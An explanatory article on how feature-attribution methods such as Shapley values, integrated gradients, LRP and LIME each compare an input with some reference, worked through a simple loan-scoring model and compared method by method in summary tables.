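# The reference behind a feature attribution: what saliency and Shapley methods compare an input with, and how to report it

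## What does a feature attribution measure?

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine learning model a score for how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. For a rejected loan application, debt might score −30 and income +20. For a photograph, each pixel gets a score, and people usually display the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which high-scoring pixels are bright. The most widely used models today are deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that these models carry out too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the parameters. Attribution methods give people another way to assess that role.

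We treat a model as a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, and returns one number, $f(x)$. An image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand numbers, so we have to pick one of them before computing an attribution.

The simplest thing to compute is the gradient, the list of slopes of $f$ at $x$. The slope for feature $i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients. Some of the earliest saliency maps showed the size of the gradient at each pixel, and the term "saliency map" still has this meaning in its narrow sense.

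Slopes can mislead, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient-based score for $x$ is zero, even though $x$ is the only feature and changing it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The slope describes small changes near the input. Someone who wants to know how much $x$ contributed is asking about a larger change, from some other value of $x$ to this one, and needs to specify that other value.

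Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define an attribution for the output at $x$ relative to a second input, $x'$, called the baseline. They argue that people assign blame the same way, by imagining the cause away and comparing. A method can also compare $x$ with a whole population of inputs, called the reference distribution. A baseline is a reference distribution with one member.

### One loan application, three sets of scores

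Suppose a lender scores applicants with the rule

$$f = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt},$$

both in thousands. An applicant with income 50 and debt 20 gets $100 - 60 = 40$. How much of that did income contribute?

A simple attribution method multiplies each coefficient by its feature's value, which gives +100 for income and −60 for debt. Chen and colleagues note that this already compares the applicant with one whose features are all zero, and that zero is often an arbitrary reference. In their example, a linear model takes height, weight and gender, and the prediction to explain is for a man. Gender gets a score of 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model if the data code male as 1.

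With an explicit baseline, the score for feature $i$ in a linear model is its coefficient times the gap between the applicant and the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the popular SHAP method, give this rule with the population average in the place of $x'$. Here it is applied to the same applicant three times:

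| Compared with | Income, debt | Score of the comparison | Income gets | Debt gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features at zero | 0, 0 | 0 | +100 | −60 | +40 |
| Average applicant | 40, 10 | 50 | +20 | −30 | −10 |
| Average approved applicant | 60, 10 | 90 | −20 | −30 | −50 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the attribution for income changes sign between the second row and the third. Both values are correct. The applicant earns more than applicants in general and less than approved ones, so income raised the score relative to the first group and lowered it relative to the second. Income can have a negative attribution, such as the −20 here, even in a model where higher income always raises the score. The coefficient on income is +2 in every row, so a raise would improve this applicant's score whichever group is used for comparison.

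The last column shows a property that most of the methods in this field share, completeness: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the reference,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. If the comparison is with a reference distribution, the average output over that distribution takes the place of $f(x')$. Lundberg and Lee write the same thing as $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$ and call it local accuracy, with $\phi_0$ as the starting value. (Their statement of the linear rule sets $\phi_0$ to the model's constant term. In the loan example that is 0, and the scores then fail to add up to 40. The starting value that works is the average output, 50.)

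Completeness is easy to see in the plots that SHAP software draws. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data protection law, contains one for a credit applicant. The model's average output for "good credit" is 0.7 and the applicant's is 0.32, so the scores must sum to −0.38. In the companion plot for "bad credit", the average is 0.3 and the applicant's output is 0.68, so the scores sum to +0.38.

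Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't distinguish between the three rows of the table, which all pass. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which compares rejected applicants with applicants who passed, notes that in credit models, exact sums show that the scores account for the chosen contrast but not whether it was the right one to choose.

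### Shapley values

In a linear model, each feature's effect does not depend on the other features, so the total is easy to divide among them. In most other models, two features may matter only in combination, and some rule has to split their joint effect. The most widely used rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a firm whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's fair pay is the amount profit rises when that employee joins a group already at work, averaged over the groups that might have been there.

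For a model, the features are the employees. Begin with every feature absent, meaning that its actual value is withheld and something else stands in for it. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output moves when feature $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that movement over all possible orders. In symbols,

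$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs over the groups of features that leave out feature $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their actual values. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With a single baseline, $v(S)$ is the output for an input that has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the baseline's values for the rest. Other ways of filling in the absent features can give different scores.

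For the loan applicant and the average applicant, the formula needs four outputs:

- neither feature switched on, (40, 10): 50
- income only, (50, 10): 70
- debt only, (40, 20): 20
- both, (50, 20): 40

If income goes first, it adds $70 - 50 = 20$, and debt then adds $40 - 70 = -30$. If debt goes first, it adds $20 - 50 = -30$, and income then adds $40 - 20 = 20$. Each feature adds the same amount in both orders, as it must for a linear model, so the Shapley values are +20 and −30, as in the table.

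Different orders give different attributions when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output goes from 0 to 1. Switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0 because the other feature is still 0, so the whole change is attributed to the feature switched on second. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders gives each an attribution of 1/2.

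Completeness follows from the construction. Along any one order, the successive changes add up to the last output minus the first, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Averaging over orders leaves this total unchanged.

People often cite a uniqueness theorem in favour of Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) lists the four conditions that only the Shapley value meets. The scores must be complete; a feature that never changes $v$ must get zero; features that always change $v$ equally must get equal scores; and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the scores for each game. The theorem takes $v$ as given, but the reference is part of $v$. Suppose one lender computes exact Shapley values against the average applicant, and another computes them against the average approved applicant. Both can cite the theorem, but they will still disagree about the sign for income.

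The number of groups $S$ doubles with every added feature, so computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for a general model with many features. Software usually samples some of the orders or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for neural networks, integrated gradients, starts from slopes and repairs the problem with flat regions. It draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, adds up the slopes along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travels:

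$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The point on the line moves from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$. In the one-feature example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, whereas the gradient at the input gave 0.

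These scores, too, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, for a reason that takes one line of calculus. As $\alpha$ increases, every feature moves at once, feature $i$ at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right side into the sum of the scores and the left side, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, into the output at the end of the line minus the output at its start. The argument requires $f$ to be reasonably smooth (the networks in common use are smooth enough) but puts no condition on $x'$. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that completeness therefore holds for any baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over finitely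 many points (500 in that article), and a gap between the total of the scores and $f(x) - f(x')$ is a sign that it needs more points.

On the loan model, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree because the slopes are constant. They differ on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so the output has slope 1 in $x_1$ and slope 0 in $x_2$. Integrated gradients therefore gives scores of 1 and 0, where the Shapley values were 1/2 and 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right. Their paper also offered a uniqueness result for integrated gradients, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and then gives sets of conditions that do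 single the method out. An attribution thus depends on two separate choices, a reference and a rule for dividing the difference. The loan example is useful because the usual rules agree there, so any change in the scores must come from the reference.

### Who reads the scores, and as what

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in use, and Shapley values were the most common attribution method. The main readers were engineers debugging models they had built, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. One firm that served lenders had risk analysts review Shapley values before launch, to check that the model relied on the features a human would use. The firm also converted the scores to percentages,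 so that a reader would learn, for example, that age accounted for 55% of the decision.

With that conversion, income accounts for 40% of the loan applicant's attribution against the average applicant, or 20 of 50 points in absolute size. Against the average approved applicant, the share is also 40%, but income's attribution has the opposite sign. Against zero, the share is 62.5%. "Income was 40% of the decision" sounds like a fact about the decision alone, and the reader can't tell which comparison produced it.

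The choice of reference matters legally to lenders in the United States, who must state the "principal reasons" when they turn down a consumer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976, and a 2026 change to the regulation left it in place. The official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who barely passed. For the applicant above, income could be a reason only under the second comparison, and only if those who barely passed earned more than 50. Under FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), lenders validate the reliability of particular explanation techniques in the setting where they will use them.

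Clinicians seem to like attributions and to bring their own comparisons to them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed fifteen German cardiovascular professionals three types of explanation for a predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked SHAP first, though one cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value is. A nurse wanted the normal range added for each blood value, and another cardiologist cared most about the change from the patient's own starting value. The normal range and the starting value are both references, but SHAP usually compares an input with an average over a data set. In this study's data, 95 of 173 observations came from patients whose condition had worsened, so an average over the data would be far from healthy.

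Even a doctor who knows the reference can read too much into a score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 43-year-old patient whose age gets a score of −0.22 in a model of heart disease, while the score for age is about zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor could infer that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient ten years on if the model were a sum of separate effects, one per feature, as the loan model is. In other models, the scores of the other features can shift as age changes. Günther and colleagues show a patient whose predicted risk falls with age when everything else about the patient is held fixed, even though the scores for age rise with age among similar patients.

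## Do all attribution methods compare the input with something else?

The formula in the loan example requires a choice of comparison, but the formulas for several popular methods don't include one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) claim in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every additive method still needs a reference point, "implicitly or explicitly". By additive they mean that the scores aim at completeness. The claim follows almost directly from that definition, since computing a total of $f(x) - f(x')$ requires an $x'$. But their survey also covers methods whose scores don't add up to any specified total, the best known of which is the plain gradient, so we have to check the claim for each method.

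A small test helps to find a reference that nobody chose. Suppose the lender stops recording income and records how far income lies above the average of 40. The rule becomes

$$f = 2 \times (\text{income} - 40) - 3 \times \text{debt} + 80,$$

and every applicant gets the same score as before. If the attribution for income changes anyway, the method must have been comparing income with the number zero, because the meaning of zero is the only thing that moved. Call this the recoding test.

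### Baselines in plain sight

In integrated gradients, the baseline determines where the straight-line path starts and how much each feature changes along it. The scores pass the recoding test as long as the user recodes the baseline along with the data. But Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that users often leave the baseline at zero.

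DeepLIFT uses a baseline at every step of a neural network. Such a network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias to get a number $z$, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to $z$. The most common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. Software computes ordinary gradients by working backwards from the output and multiplying by the slope $\sigma'(z)$ at each neuron. DeepLIFT first runs the baseline through the network, which gives each neuron a second number, $\bar z$. On the way back it replaces the slope with

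$$\frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

the average slope between the baseline's value and the input's value, and at the end it multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. Ancona and colleagues derived this form and found that DeepLIFT is usually a good and much cheaper approximation to integrated gradients. It breaks down in networks that multiply neurons together, as some recurrent networks do, and there the scores also lose completeness.

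Occlusion needs no slopes. It replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ replaced}).$$

The replacement is usually zero or a grey square. Each score has its own comparison input, which differs from $x$ in one place, so the scores need not add up to the change in output when everything is replaced. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) again, with zero as the replacement. Removing either feature drops the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1. The scores total 2, although removing both features lowers the output by only 1. The Shapley values, 1/2 each, do add up to 1. The scores also depend on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, they concentrate on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches are large.

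### A zero that nobody chose

Gradient × input, $\phi_i = x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i$, extends the coefficient-times-value rule from the loan example to any differentiable model. Like that rule, it compares the input with zero, even though $x'$ does not appear in the formula. It therefore fails the recoding test, because the score for income drops from 100 to 20 when the lender records income as a distance from its average. If the lender also records debt as a distance from its average of 10, the scores become +20 and −30, the same as the scores against the average applicant.

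Many people subtract the mean from every feature before training a neural network, for reasons unrelated to explanation. That step changes the hidden baseline from zero to the average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. In the raw coordinates, the hidden baseline is the all-zero state, which the system never visits. After normalisation, it is the mean state, which is easier to interpret but which the system may not visit either.

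Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* that gradient × input is a first-order Taylor approximation to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output at the zero input. It extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line to zero, so the estimate is off if the slope changes along the way.

The extrapolation is exact for linear models, where slopes never change. It is also exact for ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, doubling every input doubles every $z$ and therefore the output, and the same goes for any positive factor $k$:

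$$f(kx) = k f(x).$$

Now take the slope of both sides with respect to $x_i$. The chain rule puts a factor $k$ on the left, and $k$ cancels:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(kx) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The slope is thus the same at every point on the line from zero to $x$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages the slope along that line and multiplies by $x_i$, so it returns exactly gradient × input. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, which equals $f(x)$ because $f(0) = 0$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the same scaling property to prove that these scores sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey list gradient × input as complete only for linear models, which is too narrow because it is also complete for models with this scaling property.

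The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has the scaling property. At (1, 3) its slopes are 1 and 0, so gradient × input gives scores of 1 and 0, the same as integrated gradients in the previous section. The two methods can disagree when a function has biases. For example, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has biases and is flat at $x = 2$, so gradient × input gives 0 there, while integrated gradients gives 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from a different idea. It treats the output $f(x)$ as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Under the common epsilon rule, neuron $j$ passes its share $R_j$ down to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to $z_j$:

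$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon} R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value that neuron $i$ sends up, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on it, and $\epsilon$ is a small number (with the same sign as $z_j$) that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to gradient × input with the slope at each neuron replaced by $\sigma(z)/z$. When $\sigma(0) = 0$, that ratio is the average slope between zero and $z$, so LRP implicitly compares each neuron's input with zero, even though the rule doesn't explicitly subtract one output from another.

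For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP with the epsilon rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient × input in ReLU networks, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Since $z_j$ includes the bias, the rule assigns part of the output to the biases, and the input scores add up to the rest. The implicit zero reference causes problems when $\sigma(0)$ is not 0. A sigmoid neuron with $z = 0.01$ outputs about 0.5, so $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gives no meaningful attributions in sigmoid networks.

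Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, has its zero further inside. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, averages the slope of the class score over each map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted maps, and discards the negative part:

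$$\text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

This is gradient × input again, with feature maps as the input. In the simplest architecture, the network averages each map over its $Z$ positions and feeds the averages to a linear layer with weights $w_k$ and bias $b$. The slope for each value in map $k$ is then $w_k/Z$, and the attribution scores before the ReLU sum to $\sum_k w_k \times \text{mean}(A^k)$, which is $f(x) - b$. Since $b$ is the output when every feature map is zero, the scores compare the input's feature maps with maps in which no patterns are detected anywhere. After the ReLU, the displayed scores no longer add up to this difference, and in other architectures they don't add up to it even before the ReLU.

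### Masked copies and their weights

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one. The software divides the input into parts, such as patches of an image, and makes many copies with random parts hidden. It runs the model on every copy and weights each copy by how close it is to the original. Then it fits a linear function $g$ that predicts the output from a list $z$ of ones and zeros, where 1 marks a part that is still there:

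$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x_z$ is the masked copy, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of nonzero coefficients small. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. LIME's perturbation distribution consists of the copies and their weights, and both affect the scores.

The loan example showed the effect of what fills the hidden parts, but the effect of the weights is easier to overlook. An example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with features hidden by setting them to zero and no penalty. Of the four copies, the intact one gives an output of 1 and the other three give 0.

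| Weight on intact copy | Weight on each copy with one feature hidden | Weight on copy with both hidden | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

The model, the input and the fill value are the same in every row. As the weight on the fully masked copy shrinks, LIME's scores move from the Shapley values to the occlusion scores. In the second row the scores total 1.6, so they don't add up to the output difference of 1. A user who reports only that hidden features were set to zero has therefore left out part of the comparison, which is how the masked copies were weighted.

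KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP software, solves the same regression without the penalty and with one particular set of weights. A copy that keeps $|z|$ of the $d$ features gets weight

$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the intact copy and for the fully masked copy, which forces $g$ to match the model exactly on both. That restores completeness, and Lundberg and Lee proved that the resulting coefficients are the Shapley values. In the example above they are 0.5 each. The freedom that remains is in the fill. KernelSHAP fills hidden features with values from a reference sample, a finite set of inputs that the user hands to the software, which often calls it background data. (By default it draws these values without regard to the features that stay, a choice that the next section examines.)

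TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly for models made of decision trees, and whether the user sees a reference depends on a setting. In the interventional mode, the user supplies a reference sample, as with KernelSHAP. In the path-dependent mode, the software instead uses the number of training examples that went down each branch when the tree was built. Suppose a tree has one split and returns 1 if income is above 50 and 0 otherwise, and 30% of the training examples were above 50. With income absent, the path-dependent mode averages the branches and gets 0.3, so an applicant with income 60 gets an attribution of 0.7 for income. If the user instead supplies a sample of approved applicants, who all have incomes above 50, the average is 1 and the attribution is 0. The reference population in the path-dependent mode is the training data, but it is stored as branch counts inside the model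 file, where few users would look for it.

### Does the plain gradient have a baseline?

Every method above compares the input with a baseline, a reference sample or a set of altered copies, although the user often can't choose which ones. It is less clear whether the plain gradient makes such a comparison. It passes the recoding test without a reference, because the slope for income is 2 whichever income the lender codes as zero.

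The gradient does depend on units. If the lender records income in dollars but leaves debt in thousands of dollars, the slope for income falls from 2 to 0.002, and debt looks 1,500 times as important as income. Gradient × input does not change, because the income value is multiplied by 1,000 and its slope is divided by 1,000.

The flat function in the previous section had a slope of exactly zero at the input. A curve that levels off gradually lets us follow what happens as a baseline moves towards the input. Let

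$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}.$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply from 0 at $x = 0$ and is almost flat by $x = 1$. Researchers call this flattening saturation. The gradient at $x = 1$ is $5e^{-5}$, or about 0.03, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline would return the difference from zero, about 0.99. Gradient × input also gives about 0.03, because it multiplies the gradient by $x = 1$.

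One can read the gradient as a comparison with a baseline that is infinitely close to the input:

| Baseline | Output difference | Difference divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.151 |
| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 0.00035 | 0.035 |
| limit at 1 | 0 | 0.034 |

As the step shrinks, the last column converges to the gradient, by the definition of a slope, and the middle column converges to zero. An attribution, as defined in the previous section, divides up the value in the middle column, so in the limit the total it divides is zero.

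The other reading is that the gradient has no baseline because it measures something else. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local methods, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. They illustrate the difference with a model of savings, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are amounts invested. The gradient is 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But for someone who put 100 dollars into the first and 5 into the second, the first contributed more to the total, 105 dollars compared with 50.

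Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no list of scores over the inputs can be both local and complete in general. In a model made of linear pieces, such as a ReLU network, a local method should give the same scores everywhere on one piece. A complete method must account for the output, which also depends on the constant of each piece. With $d$ inputs, $d$ scores can't encode both $d$ slopes and a constant. Their example has slopes (1, 3) when both inputs are at most 1, and slopes (3, 1) when both are above 1. The gradient is (3, 1) at (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4). Integrated gradients from zero gives (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6) at those points, so the second feature scores higher at the first point and the first feature scores higher at the last. The scores change because the line from zero crosses the first piece before it reaches the second, and the first piece makes up a larger share of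 a shorter line.

The two kinds of score also differ in experiments. Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, explained its forecasts with seven methods, and correlated the scores across 500 states. The methods fell into three groups: the plain gradient, methods with an implicit baseline (gradient × input and LRP), and methods with an explicit one (integrated gradients and Shapley values). The plain gradient was almost uncorrelated with the implicit-baseline group, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. When signs were ignored, the correlation reached 0.35, so the scores differed mostly in sign. Gradient × input and LRP with the epsilon rule correlated at 0.95, as expected from the algebra for ReLU networks.

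Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a way to keep both readings. They treat an explanation as a linear function $g$ that approximates the model, not everywhere but over a chosen neighbourhood of altered copies of $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\bigr].$$

Here $\xi$ is the random alteration and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$, either in their outputs or in their slopes. Eight methods are solutions of this problem for different neighbourhoods and losses. Adding random noise to $x$ and matching slopes gives SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient. If the alteration instead multiplies $x$ by a random number between 0 and 1, the copies lie on the line from zero to $x$ and the solution is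 integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the random number is restricted to values very near 1, the solution becomes gradient × input. Random masks give LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM do not fit the scheme.

SmoothGrad therefore falls between the two readings of the gradient. On the saturating function at $x = 1$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the score from 0.034 to 0.056, and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 0.77, because some of the noisy copies land where the function is steep. The noise width thus partly plays the role that a baseline plays in other methods. Deng and colleagues have described SmoothGrad both ways. Their 2020 paper treats the noisy copies as many baselines close to the input, whereas *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) groups SmoothGrad with the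 plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but that many implementations average absolute values, which does not give the gradient of any blurred model.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any explanation that fits the model well over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all inputs. Unless the model is itself linear, no explanation is best everywhere, so the neighbourhood has to be chosen before the explanation. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear models, about tests that remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls. Gradient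 × input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal if the test removes features by setting them to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds random noise.

Whether the plain gradient needs a reference depends on what counts as one. It has no reference if the word means an input whose output we subtract from $f(x)$. If the word covers any set of other inputs whose outputs determine the scores, then an arbitrarily small neighborhood of $x$ is the gradient's reference. The first definition is more useful because it identifies a choice that the user could have made differently and that a reader needs to know. Under that definition, Sarpong and Commey's claim is true of additive methods, as they define them, but false of the gradient. They also make a weaker claim, that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the gradient's dependence on units is enough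 to support it.

### Attempts to do without a baseline

Srinivas and Fleuret regard dependence on a baseline as a defect and propose to avoid it by giving scores to the network's biases as well as to its inputs. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, their full-gradient decomposition is

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

The attributions sum to the output itself, with nothing subtracted. An example is the flat function from the previous section, written as $a - \max(0, b - x)$ with $a = b = 1$. At $x = 2$ the decomposition assigns 1 to the constant $a$ and 0 to both $b$ and $x$. The sum is correct, but $x$ gets the same zero that the plain gradient gave.

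This decomposition also compares the input with a reference. On the loan model, it gives income 100 and the constant 0. After the lender recodes income as a distance from 40, it gives income 20 and the constant 80. It therefore fails the recoding test in the same way as gradient × input, except that it assigns the missing 80 to the constant. In their proof, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, which turns the network into one without biases, and then apply the scaling argument. The hidden reference is this network with the original inputs and all the extra inputs set to zero. Its output is 0, so the subtraction is easy to miss.

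FullGrad, the saliency map that Srinivas and Fleuret build from the complete decomposition, departs further from it and is not itself complete. To make the map readable, they take absolute values, rescale each layer's map and enlarge it to the size of the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also notes that the implementation leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers.

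A more recent method, *FRInGe* (2026), uses a reference prediction instead of a reference input, so the user no longer has to decide whether a black image or a blurred one represents "nothing". The method still makes a comparison, however, and changing the reference prediction changes what the attribution measures.

### Method by method

| Method | What it compares the input with | Who sets the comparison |
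|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Inputs vanishingly close to it; no output difference | The method; the data's units set the scale |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with random noise added | The user, through the noise width |
| Gradient × input | The all-zero input, by extrapolation from the slope | The method; data preparation decides what zero means |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | Zero at every neuron | The method, once the user has picked the rule |
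| Grad-CAM | Feature maps that are all zero | The method, once the user has picked the layer |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline | The user; many programs default to zero |
| DeepLIFT | A baseline, run through the whole network | The user, who often picks zero |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature or patch replaced | The user, through the fill value and patch size |
| LIME | Masked copies, weighted by closeness | The user, through the fill and the weights, or the software's defaults |
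| KernelSHAP | Masked copies filled in from a reference sample | The user, who supplies the sample |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | A reference sample | The user, who supplies the sample |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | The training data, through counts stored in the trees | The software |

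## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

The Shapley formula needs the loan model's output when only income is present. But $2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$ can't be computed without a value for debt. Trained models have the same problem, because a model with thirty inputs needs thirty numbers every time it runs.

One literal solution is to train a separate model for every group of features, and to use one trained without debt whenever debt is absent. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, did this for survey data on drug use with ten yes-or-no features, which took $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models. Thirty features would take more than a billion. The scores would also describe many models instead of the one in use. Most software therefore keeps a single model and fills in the absent features with stand-in values, so the scores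 depend on how it picks those values.

### Six fill-in rules

Write $x_S$ for the actual values of the features we keep and $z$ for the stand-in values of the others. All the common rules have the form

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_S}\bigl[f(x_S, z)\bigr],$$

which is the average output when we draw $z$ from some distribution $q_S$. They differ only in $q_S$. In the table, $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, $p$ is the distribution of inputs in the reference population, and the last column applies each rule to the loan applicant with debt kept at 20.

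| Fill-in rule | $q_S$ | Stand-in for the missing income |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | always $x'_{\bar S}$ | The baseline's income |
| Marginal | $p(X_{\bar S})$ | The income of a randomly chosen applicant |
| Product of marginals | $\prod_{j \in \bar S} p(X_j)$ | The same, but if several features are missing, each comes from a different applicant |
| Uniform | constant over the range of possible values | Any possible income, all equally likely |
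| Conditional | $p(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$ | The income of a random applicant who also owes 20 |
| Causal | $p(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S))$ | The income a random applicant would have if someone set their debt to 20 |

Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* treats the single baseline as marginal fill-in with a population of one, and the other five as the main classes in the literature.

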